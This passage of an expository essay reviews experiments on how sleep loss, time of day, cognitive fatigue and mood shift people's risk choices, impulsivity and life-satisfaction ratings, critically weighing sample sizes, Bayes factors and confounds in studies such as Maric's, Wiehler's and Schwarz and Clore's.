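Noise moves choices toward an even split whichever option a person prefers, which helps to identify it. If the same woman normally takes 70 of 100 gambles when the alternative is a sure loss, guessing will lower that number to 64. *Sex moderates the effects of total sleep deprivation and sleep restriction* (Lim, Boardman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2007 experiment by McKenna and colleagues with this pattern. People usually avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, and after one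 sleepless night McKenna's participants did less of both. Lim and her co-authors take this to mean that sleep loss made people less sensitive to risk, but noisier choices could have produced the same result.

*Human risk taking and metabolic state* (2026) reports more direct evidence of noise. Its model includes a consistency parameter, β, like the one Morris and colleagues used for choices between homes. One sleepless night lowered β slightly, so people's choices became more random, but it did not credibly change how much risk they took.

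### A week of short nights

The University of Zurich's *Chronic Lack of Sleep Increases Risk-Seeking* describes an experiment in which Angelina Maric and colleagues (2017) had 14 healthy male students, aged 18 to 28, sleep five hours a night for a week. Twice a day, the students chose between a gamble with a known chance of paying out and a smaller sum for certain. Eleven of the 14 took more risk than they did with about eight hours' sleep, and their risk-taking increased as the week went on. A single sleepless night had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

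If sleep made no difference and each student was equally likely to become bolder or more cautious, at least 11 of the 14 would move in the same direction about 6% of the time. That count ignores how much each student changed and the rise over the week, which both make chance a less likely explanation. So the experiment is reasonable evidence that a week of short nights made these students gamble more. It is weak evidence that one sleepless night has no effect, because a study of 14 people can easily miss an effect. However, *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) describes another study in which people took more risk on two other tasks after several short nights but not after one sleepless night.

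The claim that attracted most attention was that the students didn't notice the change. Christian Baumann, who led the research group, said that people who take more risks because they lack sleep are not aware of it. He based this on the students' own ratings of their risk-taking, which were the same as when they slept normally. But a study of 14 people has an 80% chance of detecting a change in average self-ratings only if the change is at least about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes. If the students had partly noticed, and their ratings had moved by half a standard deviation, the researchers would probably have missed it.

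It is also unclear whether a student who rates his risk-taking as normal has failed to notice a change. In the study by Frey and colleagues, people's descriptions of how much risk they take were almost uncorrelated with their choices between lotteries. When the student rates himself, he may be thinking of how he drives or whether he speaks up in seminars, which may not have changed. A better test would ask him whether he had taken more gambles than in the rested week, and pay him for a correct answer. If he got that wrong, he might still be right about what he wanted now, like the high-school students who changed their minds about busing without noticing.

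Maric and her co-authors also found that riskier choices went with shallower sleep in the right prefrontal cortex, a region that earlier research had linked to risk-taking. Since this is only a correlation, Baumann's group planned an experiment to change the depth of sleep. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Decision-making After Sleep Restriction* lists the trial as completed. Participants had two weeks of short nights, and in one of those weeks they heard sounds meant to deepen sleep in the prefrontal cortex. If the sounds deepened sleep there and people took less risk that week, shallow sleep in that region would probably be a cause of the riskier choices.

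### The same preference, different information

Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015), in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, tried to measure preference and strategy separately. They tested 29 people in Singapore, once after a night's sleep and once after a night without sleep. In one task, people chose between a sure gain and a gamble that would pay more or nothing. The researchers estimated how much the gamble had to be worth for each person to take it half the time. The average was 1.48 times the sure amount when people were rested and 1.52 times after a sleepless night.

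Individuals also kept their places relative to one another. The extra return that a person demanded for taking a risk correlated 0.78 between the two sessions, so the stable average probably didn't hide some people becoming much bolder and others much more cautious. But the estimate of the average change is imprecise. Its rough 95% interval runs from −0.17 to +0.25, which is wide given that rested people demanded an extra return of only 0.48. The researchers also had to exclude about a quarter of the participants, because their choices never crossed the halfway point.

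What did change was the information people relied on. Consider two gambles against a sure $5:

| Gamble | Average payoff | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of $32 | $8.00 | 25% |
| 75% chance of $10.70 | about $8.00 | 75% |

Someone who compares average payoffs treats the two gambles alike, while someone who looks only at the chance of winning will prefer the one that pays $10.70, and needs no arithmetic to choose it. Mullette-Gillman and his co-authors designed the task so that average payoff and chance of winning were uncorrelated, then calculated how much of the variation in each person's choices each could explain. In the rested session, each explained 19%. After the sleepless night, average payoff explained 15% and chance of winning 23%.

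The total stayed at 38%. If people had just become more careless, both kinds of information should have explained less, so this result counts against noise as the main effect. But the shift was small and did not appear in a matching task about losses.

Whether this shift toward the chance of winning is a change of strategy depends on why people made it. Anyone who cares more about winning something than about how much they win prefers good odds, and the calculations above can't distinguish that preference from a shortcut. The researchers' best evidence for a shortcut is that people whose reactions slowed more on a separate attention test also tended to shift more. That correlation was −0.47 among 18 people, which is barely statistically significant.

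A shift in the information people use could also explain an earlier result. In 2011, Venkatraman and colleagues let people improve gambles that had five possible outcomes. After a sleepless night, people became more inclined to raise the possible gains than to reduce the possible losses. The researchers tested directly for a change in how people weigh losses against gains and found none, even though people's choices seemed to show that they cared less about losing. Mullette-Gillman and his co-authors also found no change in this weighting, and suggest that people may have been simplifying how they dealt with gains.

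Their rested session began at 10:15 in the morning and the sleepless one at 7:45, so some of the difference may be due to the time of day. Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, kept 13 people awake for 39 hours in constant conditions and had them play the balloon-pumping game every two hours. The number of pumps varied over that period.

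### Learning from losses

Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of sleep loss and decision-making published since 2014, with 2,276 participants in all. Nine of the studies found that people made riskier decisions after losing sleep. Six found no significant effect, including three that used economic tasks such as waiting for a larger reward. These counts suggest that the choice of task matters, but they don't show how large the effect of sleep loss is, since a small study can miss a real effect.

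An important difference between tasks is whether players see their results as they go. In the balloon game, every pump earns money until the balloon bursts, so players can learn when to stop. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback are resistant* (Sundelin, Bayard and colleagues, 2019) argues that sleepy people may react less to bad outcomes and so learn less from them. A player who keeps pumping after several bursts will look bold, although she may want no more risk than anyone else.

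For *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and tested them on a gambling game with dice. The students chose riskier bets than before. They could still use good results but had become worse at using bad ones. This is a serious confound when learning about someone's preferences, because their choices partly depend on how well they remember and respond to what has just happened.

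Sundelin and her co-authors did not show participants the outcomes of their gambles. The 25 participants spent two nights with about four hours' sleep and, on another occasion, two nights with about eight. They then chose between keeping part of a sum of money and gambling for all of it, with the odds set so that both options were worth the same on average. They took 39.8% of the gambles when rested and 37.1% when short of sleep. They felt much sleepier after the short nights, rating themselves 7.6 on a nine-point scale against 4.2 when rested, so a failure to notice the missing sleep doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect on gambling.

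### Why a small estimate is not proof of no effect

Sundelin and her co-authors calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, of 0.275. This means the results were about 3.6 times as likely if sleep loss had no effect as they were under the alternative. But the alternative covers a range of possible effects, many of them large, so the Bayes factor is little evidence against a small effect. A rough 95% interval for the change in this study runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of almost 5.

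Lane, Capdevila and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about a similar result in *Limited change in adolescent value-based risk choices following acute sleep restriction*. They randomly assigned adolescents aged 14 to 17 to two nights of either 6 or 9.5 hours in bed, and analysed the choices of the 41 who completed the experiment as instructed. On a task that displayed the odds and prizes, the sleep-restricted group chose to gamble an estimated 0.8 percentage points more often (95% interval −6.2 to +8.0).

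A study like this could easily produce an estimate of 0.8 if the true effect were a rise of 5 points or a fall of 4. Before interpreting the estimate, Lane and colleagues also specified a range of effects too small to matter in practice. Only about 21% of the probability fell inside that range, so their analysis made an effect large enough to matter more probable than a negligible one, but it gave little idea of the direction. The Bayes factor was 1.85 in favour of no effect, which is close to no evidence either way.

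Lane and her co-authors acknowledge other limits in the design. The restricted group had been awake for 16 hours when they did the task and the other group for 12. Both groups did it at a time of day when people tend to be alert, which may have hidden some of the effect. Adolescents also take many of their real risks in front of friends or when their emotions are strong, and this task involved neither.

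Sleep loss could change other things even if a precise estimate showed no change in gambling. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025), a review, warns that overall scores can hide effects on the processes behind them. In the Singapore experiment, for example, people demanded about the same return for taking a risk after losing sleep but relied on different information.

### Differences between men and women

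An average can also stay the same because people respond in opposite directions. Lim and her co-authors tested 24 women and 23 men when well rested and again after either 24 hours awake or four nights of four hours in bed. Every choice was between a safer and a riskier gamble. When gains were at stake, women became more cautious after both kinds of sleep loss, while men did not change. When losses were at stake, men took more risk after 24 hours awake, while women did not change.

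The results only partly matched the researchers' prediction that women would become more cautious and men bolder with both gains and losses. Each combination of sex and type of sleep loss included only about a dozen people. The result for women and gains deserves the most confidence, because Lim and her co-authors cite two earlier experiments that also found women more cautious after a sleepless night. Men became bolder in one of those experiments and did not change in the other.

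All 14 students in Maric's study were men, so if men and women respond differently to sleep loss, the results may not apply to women. Two studies with different proportions of men and women could also reach different averages and both be correct.

### Choosing at the wrong time of day

People can be sleepy without having lost much sleep. In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014) recruited people who are naturally most alert in the morning or evening and randomly assigned them to sessions at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. Of the 202 who took part, 87 had sessions at the time of day when they are less alert.

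In each of 50 rounds, participants divided tokens between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one, chosen with equal odds. Putting the same number of tokens in each account guaranteed a fixed payment. But one account was usually cheaper, so people could increase their average winnings by putting more into it and accepting some risk.

Each person made enough choices for the researchers to check whether they fit any stable ranking. Suppose that in one round someone can have up to 100 tokens in X, up to 50 in Y, or any mixture on the straight line between. She chooses 20 in X and 40 in Y. In another round the limits are reversed, and she chooses 40 in X and 20 in Y. In each round she could have had the mixture she chose in the other, with room for more tokens. If she prefers more tokens to fewer, the first choice implies that she ranks 20 in X and 40 in Y higher, and the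 second implies the opposite, so the two choices can't fit the same ranking. If sleepiness made people choose more randomly, such contradictions should become more common.

People tested at the wrong time of day were about as consistent as the others, but they took more risk. This is some of the best evidence that a temporary state can change a preference rather than just add noise, but it doesn't establish how large the shift is, or even that there is one. The journal version, *Sleepiness, choice consistency, and risk preferences*, reports that on a stricter test that also took sex into account, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

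Consistency doesn't rule out a change of strategy, either. A sleepy participant could save effort by moving the pointer to the middle of the line in every round. Her choices would pass the test perfectly, because someone maximising the average logarithm of their winnings would make the same ones. She would also be taking more risk than someone who always put equal numbers of tokens in the two accounts. An observer would mistake her effort-saving rule for a coherent appetite for risk.

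### Short sleep at home

In *Winning and Losing*, McElroy and Dickinson combined lack of sleep with the wrong time of day. Their 149 participants slept at home and went about their usual lives. They tried to sleep five to six hours a night for one week and eight to nine for another, in random order, with a week of recovery in between. Wrist monitors recorded averages of 5.6 hours in the short week and 7.2 in the long one. At the end of each week, at either 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m., they played almost the same gambling game that Sundelin and colleagues had used.

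The researchers' main model gives these changes in the share of gambles taken, in percentage points, compared with well-rested people at their preferred time of day:

| | Preferred time of day | Wrong time of day |
|---|---|---|
| Well rested | 0 | +5.5 |
| Short of sleep | +3.6 | +5.0 |

A week of short nights therefore made people gamble more at their preferred time of day, but made almost no difference at their non-preferred time. Sundelin's and Lane's experiments don't contradict an effect of 3.6 points, which lies inside both their intervals, though close to the top of Sundelin's. The effect also appeared in a game that doesn't depend on learning from feedback.

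The estimates are probably less certain than the published statistics suggest. McElroy and Dickinson's model allows people to differ in how often they gamble, but assumes that sleep loss affects everyone in the same way, except for differences due to the time of day. If people respond differently, as Lim's results suggest, the margin of error on the 3.6-point estimate should be wider. The estimate for well-rested people at the wrong time is even less certain, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 11 points.

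Familiarity with the game had a larger effect than a week of short nights. The share of gambles people took fell by 5.5 points the second time they played, and a separate group of 30 who slept well in both weeks also became more cautious. Because the researchers randomised the order of the weeks, familiarity should not have biased their comparison, but it would bias any study that always tested people rested first and sleepy second.

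The figures also conflict with the simple model in which a report is the sum of a preference, the effect of a state and random error. Lack of sleep and the wrong time of day each seem to raise risk-taking, but together they raise it by much less than the sum of their separate effects. Subtracting a fixed amount for lack of sleep would therefore overcorrect the answers of anyone questioned at the wrong time of day.

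## Fatigue: less consistent, or different, preferences

A day of concentrating can leave people mentally tired even after a full night's sleep. This cognitive fatigue might move everyone's preferences the same way, or it might move different people's in different directions. Suppose four rested people demand extra returns of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for taking a gamble, and when tired, they demand 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. The average is 0.5 both times, but the correlation between the two sessions is zero. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that fatigue had no effect.

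### Ninety minutes of letters

*Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015) reports a milder version of this pattern. Mullette-Gillman also led the Singapore sleep experiment. For 60 to 90 minutes, students watched letters appear one at a time and pressed a button to indicate whether each matched the letter two places earlier. A control group watched a nature series or Disney cartoons. Both groups chose between sure amounts and gambles before and after.

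The students who did the letter task reported much more fatigue than the controls, but their average risk preference did not shift detectably, for gains or for losses. Their scores before and after the task were less closely related, however:

| Correlation between the two sessions | Control | Fatigued |
|---|---|---|
| Risk preference, gains | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Risk preference, losses | 0.74 | 0.32 |
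| Reliance on average payoff rather than chance of winning, gains | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Reliance on average payoff rather than chance of winning, losses | 0.77 | 0.41 |

These differences are doubtful for several reasons. The final groups had 25 controls and 47 fatigued students, but the researchers had randomly assigned only the first 44 recruits. They later added 32 people to the fatigue group without random assignment, so most of that group could have differed from the controls for reasons other than fatigue. They noticed the lower correlations only after looking at the data. Five of their ten comparisons were statistically significant, but only the one for risk preference with gains remains significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. That comparison includes only 14 controls, because the researchers could not estimate a risk preference in both sessions for the rest.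 It would also be surprising if about an hour of a letter task made preferences less consistent than a night without sleep did, since the same measure after a sleepless night still correlated 0.78 with the rested session.

If the drop is real, it probably doesn't mean that tired students chose at random. As in the sleep experiment, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues found no sign that payoffs and odds influenced tired students' choices less than those of the controls. The tired students' choices seem to have been about as orderly as before but to have followed a somewhat different pattern. Testing people twice while tired would help show what had happened. If the two tired sessions agreed with each other but not with the rested one, fatigue would have changed each person's preferences, and averaging several tired answers would not recover the rested ones.

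### A full day of mental work

Researchers disagree about whether a short task should be enough to change people's choices. The theory of ego depletion holds that self-control draws on a limited resource that a task of about ten minutes can run down. But *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) notes that several preregistered experiments, in which the researchers had published their plans in advance, failed to reproduce the effect. One version of the theory identifies the resource as blood sugar, but studies of that idea show no effect on average, according to the neuroscientist Antonius Wiehler in Scientific American's *Why Thinking Hard Wears You Out*.

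Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione (2016), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions*, report that they had also failed to find an effect in under an hour, so they made people work for about six hours. Some of their 58 participants did hard versions of two tasks, remembering the letter three places back and switching often between two rules for sorting letters. Others did easy versions, or read and played video games for most of the day. About once a minute during the tasks, participants chose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later, knowing they would really receive one of their choices.

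The researchers had adjusted the sums the day before so that each person would initially take the immediate money about half the time. Guessing would have kept that share at one half, so noise is an unlikely explanation for any shift. The share rose over the day only in the hard group, and it differed significantly from one half only after about four and a half hours. The evidence for a difference between the groups was also weak, with a p-value of 0.039 on a test that counted only a difference in the predicted direction and about 0.08 if the usual test had been used. A result like this needs replication when researchers have lengthened an experiment after repeated failures until an effect appeared.

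In *A neuro-metabolic account* (2022), Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues from the same laboratory had 24 people do the hard tasks and 16 the easy ones for six and a quarter hours. Each person also made 1,260 choices between €50 with a drawback and a smaller sum with little or no drawback. The drawback could be a delay of up to a year, half an hour of the sorting task after the experiment, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a risk of getting nothing.

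With so many choices, the researchers could estimate a shift and a loss of consistency separately. In outline, their model was

$$P(\text{low-cost option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\beta (V_{\text{low}} - V_{\text{high}}) + b]}}$$

Here β measures consistency, as in the models of choices between homes, and *b* is a constant bias toward the lower-cost option. When a person values two options equally, they have a 50% chance of choosing the lower-cost one if *b* is 0, and a 60% chance if *b* is 0.4. A third parameter, used to calculate the values, measures how steeply someone discounts a reward as its cost rises.

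Over the day, *b* rose more in the hard group than in the easy group (p = 0.02). The groups did not detectably differ in how β changed (p = 0.63) or in how the steepness of discounting changed. Bownds (2022) quotes a news report that the hard group made about 10% more impulsive choices. The shift appeared for delay and both kinds of effort, but not for risk (p = 0.98).

The result for risk fits the Singapore experiment, which also found no average change in how people gambled. This suggests that the two groups of researchers got different results partly because they asked about different things, not only because of the difference between six hours and 90 minutes. Fatigue may make people less willing to wait or exert themselves without changing their attitude to lotteries.

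### Whether a tired person is wrong to prefer less effort

When the extra work was due that same evening, the tired participants may have been reporting their preferences accurately. Someone who has just sorted letters for six hours has good reason to want more money for another half-hour, because it will be more unpleasant than it would have been in the morning. If she turns down €50 for the extra work, her choice reflects a real change in her preference.

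Waiting for money is different, because a bank transfer that arrives in three months takes no effort to receive and she will have recovered by then. If she would have chosen to wait that morning, and the next morning wishes she had, her evening choice looks more like a bias. The researchers didn't ask participants the next day whether they stood by their choices, which would have been a useful check.

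Experiments from other laboratories mostly concern effort. *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice* (Steward and Chib) found that mentally tired people more often gave up larger rewards that required more effort. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021) found that willingness to work for a reward falls with fatigue even from one moment to the next. However, *Perceived fatigue does not alter effort-based decision making but does undermine confidence* (Dekerle, 2024) found that tired people chose as much effort as before, though they took longer to decide and were less confident that they could manage the harder actions. None of these results directly concerns willingness to wait for money. *Impact of Overtraining on Cognitive Function in Endurance Athletes*,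 a review, describes an experiment in which overtrained athletes came to favor immediate rewards more, but that experiment also came from the Paris laboratory.

People's sense of fatigue was a poor guide to whether their choices had shifted. In Wiehler and colleagues' experiment, self-rated fatigue rose about equally in both groups, but only the hard group's choices shifted. Each participant experienced only the easy or the hard day, so the two groups may have given the same rating to different amounts of fatigue. Either way, someone who tried to correct her answers for how tired she felt would have made about the same correction after the easy day as after the hard one.

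### The proposed brain mechanism

The Paris researchers trace the shift to the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which people use both for the letter tasks and for choosing between immediate and later rewards. Blain and colleagues' brain scans showed that activity in part of this region during the money choices fell over the day in the hard group but not in the comparison group. Earlier experimenters had disrupted the region with magnetic pulses, which made people choose immediate rewards more often. *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, another stimulation experiment, found that disrupting it made people less willing to do mental work for a reward, but the evidence is weak (a Bayes factor of 3).

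Wiehler and his co-authors think the region becomes harder to use because hard thinking releases glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. Too much of it outside the cells can be harmful, so the brain would have to clear it away, and people would rely on the region less in the meantime. By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate there than the easy group, but mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group. The news report that Bownds quotes misleadingly describes a rise of about 8% in the hard group.

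A second measurement fits the theory better. Glutamate and a related substance moved more freely in the hard group as the day went on, which may mean that more of them was outside the cells. People with a larger increase in this movement also tended to shift further toward options that took less effort or waiting, with a correlation of 0.43. But the study can't show that glutamate caused the shift, as its authors acknowledge. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Does a Long Day of Thinking Tire You Out*, Wiehler says researchers are still far from being able to conclude that mental work causes a toxic build-up. People's choices changed whether or not this explanation is right.

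### Judges and the order of cases

Researchers have also looked for signs of fatigue in the records of people who make decisions for a living. Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse, or pushes people toward whatever is easiest. The best-known evidence comes from Shai Danziger and colleagues, who found in a 2011 study of parole hearings that judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or just after a food break. They suggested that tired judges choose the safe option of keeping the prisoner in prison.

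This interpretation requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits. The researchers thought the order was plausibly random, but critics disagreed. Suppose half of prisoners with a lawyer get parole but only 15% of those without one do, and prisoners without lawyers usually come last before each break. The approval rate would then fall from 50% to 15% during every session and recover after every meal, even if the judges never tired. Judges could also create this pattern by postponing long cases until after lunch, if longer cases more often end in parole.

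Much of the debate has been about whether the original effect was too large to believe. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) mentions an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later court studies on both sides. The largest study in Choudhury and Saravanan's review covers 39,157 arraignments, at which judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and reports small and inconsistent effects.

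### Nurses on overlapping shifts

Andersson and his co-authors avoided the problem of case order by studying a Swedish medical advice line. Calls go to nurses in an essentially random order, and the nurse rates on a five-step scale how urgently the caller needs to be seen. The researchers registered their analysis before obtaining the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, to be safe, and would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint.

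Their best comparison used the early afternoon, when shifts overlap. Morning-shift nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and afternoon-shift nurses for 0.6 hours, but both answered calls from the same queue. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break. All four tests gave Bayes factors above 22 in favour of no effect.

Like the Bayes factor in Sundelin's sleep experiment, these Bayes factors are weak evidence against a small effect. In the afternoon comparison, the tired nurses' ratings were 0.07 steps higher, as predicted, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.15. The test compared "no effect" with an alternative in which shifts had a standard deviation of ten steps, so the alternative gave more than two-thirds of its probability to shifts larger than the whole scale. If it had assumed shifts of around 0.3 steps, the size the study was designed to detect,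 the Bayes factor would have been about 1.4 in favour of a fatigue effect, which is almost no evidence either way.

The interval excludes an effect of 0.3 steps, and the differences around breaks were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Fatigue therefore had at most a small influence on these nurses' ratings.

In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and to 21.1% at around midnight. People who call a nurse at midnight, when ordinary clinics are closed, probably have more urgent problems, but a researcher could easily have attributed the increase to fatigue.

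### Judgments and preferences

The nurses' results don't contradict the Paris experiments, because an urgency rating is a judgment about what a patient needs, which can be right or wrong, rather than a personal preference. Nurses have training and a computerised guide to help them make that judgment, and a duty to get it right however they feel. Late in a shift, a nurse can want to go home much more than she did at the start and still rate chest pain the same way.

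Similarly, the Paris participants kept sorting letters accurately all day, with about 95% correct in the first experiment, while their choices about money drifted. Blain and colleagues suggest that people made up for their fatigue on the letter tasks, where correct answers earned money, but had no reason to do so when merely stating a preference. If so, fatigue should affect preferences more than professional judgments, and we can't use evidence about judges or nurses to decide how far to trust what a tired person says she wants. Researchers could test this better by asking nurses on both of the overlapping shifts, at the same hour, to choose between money now and more money later.

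## Mood: how far present feeling colours judgments of one's life

A long shift can tire a nurse and put her in a bad mood. If someone then asks how satisfied she is with her life, the mood may lower her answer even though nothing important has changed since the morning. Life satisfaction isn't a preference, but people rely on such judgments when they decide whether to leave a job or a marriage.

### Mood as information

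Reviewing everything that matters in a life would take hours. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people instead ask themselves how they feel about their life and treat their current mood as the answer, although something unrelated may have caused that mood. Anger is harder to misread in this way, because an angry person usually knows what they are angry about.

A rival theory is that a sad mood brings sad memories to mind, so people judge their lives from an unrepresentative sample. On both theories, sad people should give lower ratings. The theories differ when a person realises that something irrelevant caused the mood. On the rival theory, the rating should stay low because the sad memories would still be there. On Schwarz and Clore's theory, the rating should recover because the person stops treating the mood as evidence about their life.

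This is an example of explaining away, which means lowering one's belief in one cause of an observation after learning of another cause that would produce it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that her life is going badly and, separately, a 30% chance of rain. Either would put her in a low mood, and nothing else would. If she notices only that her mood is low, she should conclude that

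$$P(\text{life going badly} \mid \text{low mood}) = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.45$$

If she then sees that it is raining, the rain fully accounts for her mood, and the probability returns to 0.2. Schwarz and Clore also predicted that someone who feels low in circumstances that ought to cheer them up would take the mood as stronger evidence that something is wrong.

### The soundproof room and the telephone calls

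In the first experiment of *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Schwarz and Clore had 61 students describe a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, to put them in a matching mood. The students believed they were filling a 25-minute wait during a study of memory for sounds. They sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that they told some students the room had made others feel tense and depressed, told some it had made others elated, and told the rest nothing.

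Describing a sad event barely lowered students' life satisfaction if they could blame the room for how they felt. The sad memory was just as fresh in their minds, so this result favours Schwarz and Clore's theory over the rival one. Students in a happy mood showed no such effect from what they had heard about the room. Schwarz and Clore suggest that people look harder for an explanation when they feel bad.

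A later experiment also suggests that the feeling matters more than the memory. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Strack et al. (1985)*, people who relived one event as vividly as possible rated their happiness at 8.1 on average if it was pleasant and 6.9 if it was unpleasant. Among others, who described three events in a few sentences each, the average was lower after pleasant events (5.8) than after unpleasant ones (7.4). Perhaps they recalled the events without much feeling and compared the present with them.

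In the second and much more famous 1983 experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 people, either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of rain. She first asked some of them in passing, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" She told others that the study was about weather and mood, and didn't mention the weather to the rest. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but only if she hadn't mentioned the weather. Mentioning it raised the ratings on rainy days and made no difference on sunny ones.

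Knowing about the effect in general doesn't seem to prevent it. In a short magazine piece, *Norbert Schwarz* (2009), Schwarz admits that gloomy skies still fool him. This fits the theory, under which people must connect their mood with its cause while making the judgment to avoid the effect.

Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, went much further, claiming that these reports do not reflect a stable inner state at all, because people form them on the spot. That can't be a complete account, because passing moods don't last for years, and Willroth, John and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Short-Term Variability in Life Satisfaction*, cite correlations of about 0.50 between people's ratings of their lives five to 12 years apart.

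### Weather in large surveys

The telephone experiment found a gap of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is implausibly large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse differ by only about 1.5 points. The estimate is also imprecise. Two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call made six groups of about 14 people each, so a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 3.0 points.

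Large surveys find that the weather has a tiny effect on life satisfaction or none. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) found none among about a million Americans. Schwarz and Clore had picked days when they expected the weather to matter most, so Lucas and Lawless also looked at days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season, or that differed from the days before, and found no larger effect.

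Researchers disagree on how to describe some of these results. Simonsohn calls the effect of weather in 90,000 answers to an Australian household survey "basically zero", while *The temperature effect on perceived income* (Sun, Xiang and Jiang, 2024) cites the same analysis as evidence that weather matters. Both can be right, because in a sample that size a difference of about 0.02 points between two halves would be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

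Other surveys have found small effects of weather. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, found one in Canada that was stronger among women and people in poor health. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier*, reports slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days in China. But a study described in the blog post *Happy Weather* found that men cared three times as much about sunshine as women did. Contradictory differences between groups are not surprising when the overall effect is close to zero.

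These surveys are good evidence against the 1983 result and weak evidence against the theory behind it. If the weather affects life satisfaction through mood, then

$$\text{change in satisfaction} = \text{change in mood} \times \text{share that carries over}$$

Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, notes that studies have largely failed to find any effect of the weather on mood. If rain lowers mood by 0.1 points and 40% of that carries over to life satisfaction, life satisfaction will fall by 0.04 points, which is hard to detect. At the same rate, a quarrel that lowered mood by 3 points would lower life satisfaction by 1.2 points. The weather surveys can't rule out this larger effect, and Simonsohn agrees that they don't refute the theory that mood colours judgments of one's life. To test it, researchers have to change people's moods by more than the weather does.

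### Changing people's moods directly

Yap and colleagues (2017) tried nine times to replicate the effect of mood on life satisfaction, with 118 to 401 people in each experiment. Most of the effects were absent or much smaller than the original ones. The samples were large enough to detect an effect of the original size. The 1983 gap was about one standard deviation, and even the smallest sample, if split into two equal groups, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference half that size. The smaller experiments could still have missed a small effect.

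*Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic* (O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) appears to show that low mood, in this case from isolation, colours people's judgments of their lives. In May 2020, the researchers telephoned 200 kidney transplant patients from a hospital in Birmingham, England, who had been staying at home for about seven weeks to avoid infection. The interviewer first asked 114 of them, chosen at random, how the pandemic was making them feel. These patients then rated their satisfaction with life 1.0 point higher on a ten-point scale than the other 86 did (95% interval 0.5 to 1.5), and they had less desire to change their lives.

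O'Donnell and her co-authors conclude that the question led patients to blame the pandemic for their low mood and stop counting it against their lives. However, patients who got the question also rated their happiness at that moment 0.64 points higher. Under Schwarz and Clore's theory, naming the cause of a mood should change what people infer from it but not the mood itself. The patients may have felt better because someone from the hospital had asked how they were. The comparison group got no friendly question, so the trial can't separate the two explanations. Asking that group about something unrelated, such as their plans for dinner, would have helped.

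The pandemic also differs from a soundproof room because it was a real part of these patients' lives. Once the interviewer mentioned it, some may have decided that "life as a whole" shouldn't include a temporary emergency. They would then have been answering a slightly different question, and both answers could have been right.

Askim and Knardahl (2021), in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, tested whether mood changes people's answers about their work, health and personality. In a two-hour session, 67 Norwegian employees saw pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, with matching film music, in random order. In each mood they answered the same questions by marking a point on a line, which makes an earlier answer harder to repeat from memory. Mood had some influence on answers to only four of the 20 questions, three about work (overload, support from colleagues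 and chances to develop) and one about agreeableness. If each question was tested once at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

This is reassuring for anyone who runs staff surveys, but it is a poor test of whether people use their mood as information. The researchers had told participants that the pictures and music might influence their mood, and one of the pictures stayed on the screen while they answered. Schwarz and Clore would also have predicted little effect here, because they held that mood should distort answers when its cause has not been explained, and in this study the cause was obvious.

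Like tiredness, mood biases a survey when all the respondents share it. Askim and Knardahl give the example of redundancy rumours, which could lower the mood of a whole workforce.

### Broad and narrow questions

A question about a whole life is vague enough that people might think their mood is relevant to it, whereas a narrower question usually brings more specific facts to mind. *Happy Weather* reports that sunshine slightly affected people's satisfaction with life but had no detectable effect on their satisfaction with their job, home, health or free time.

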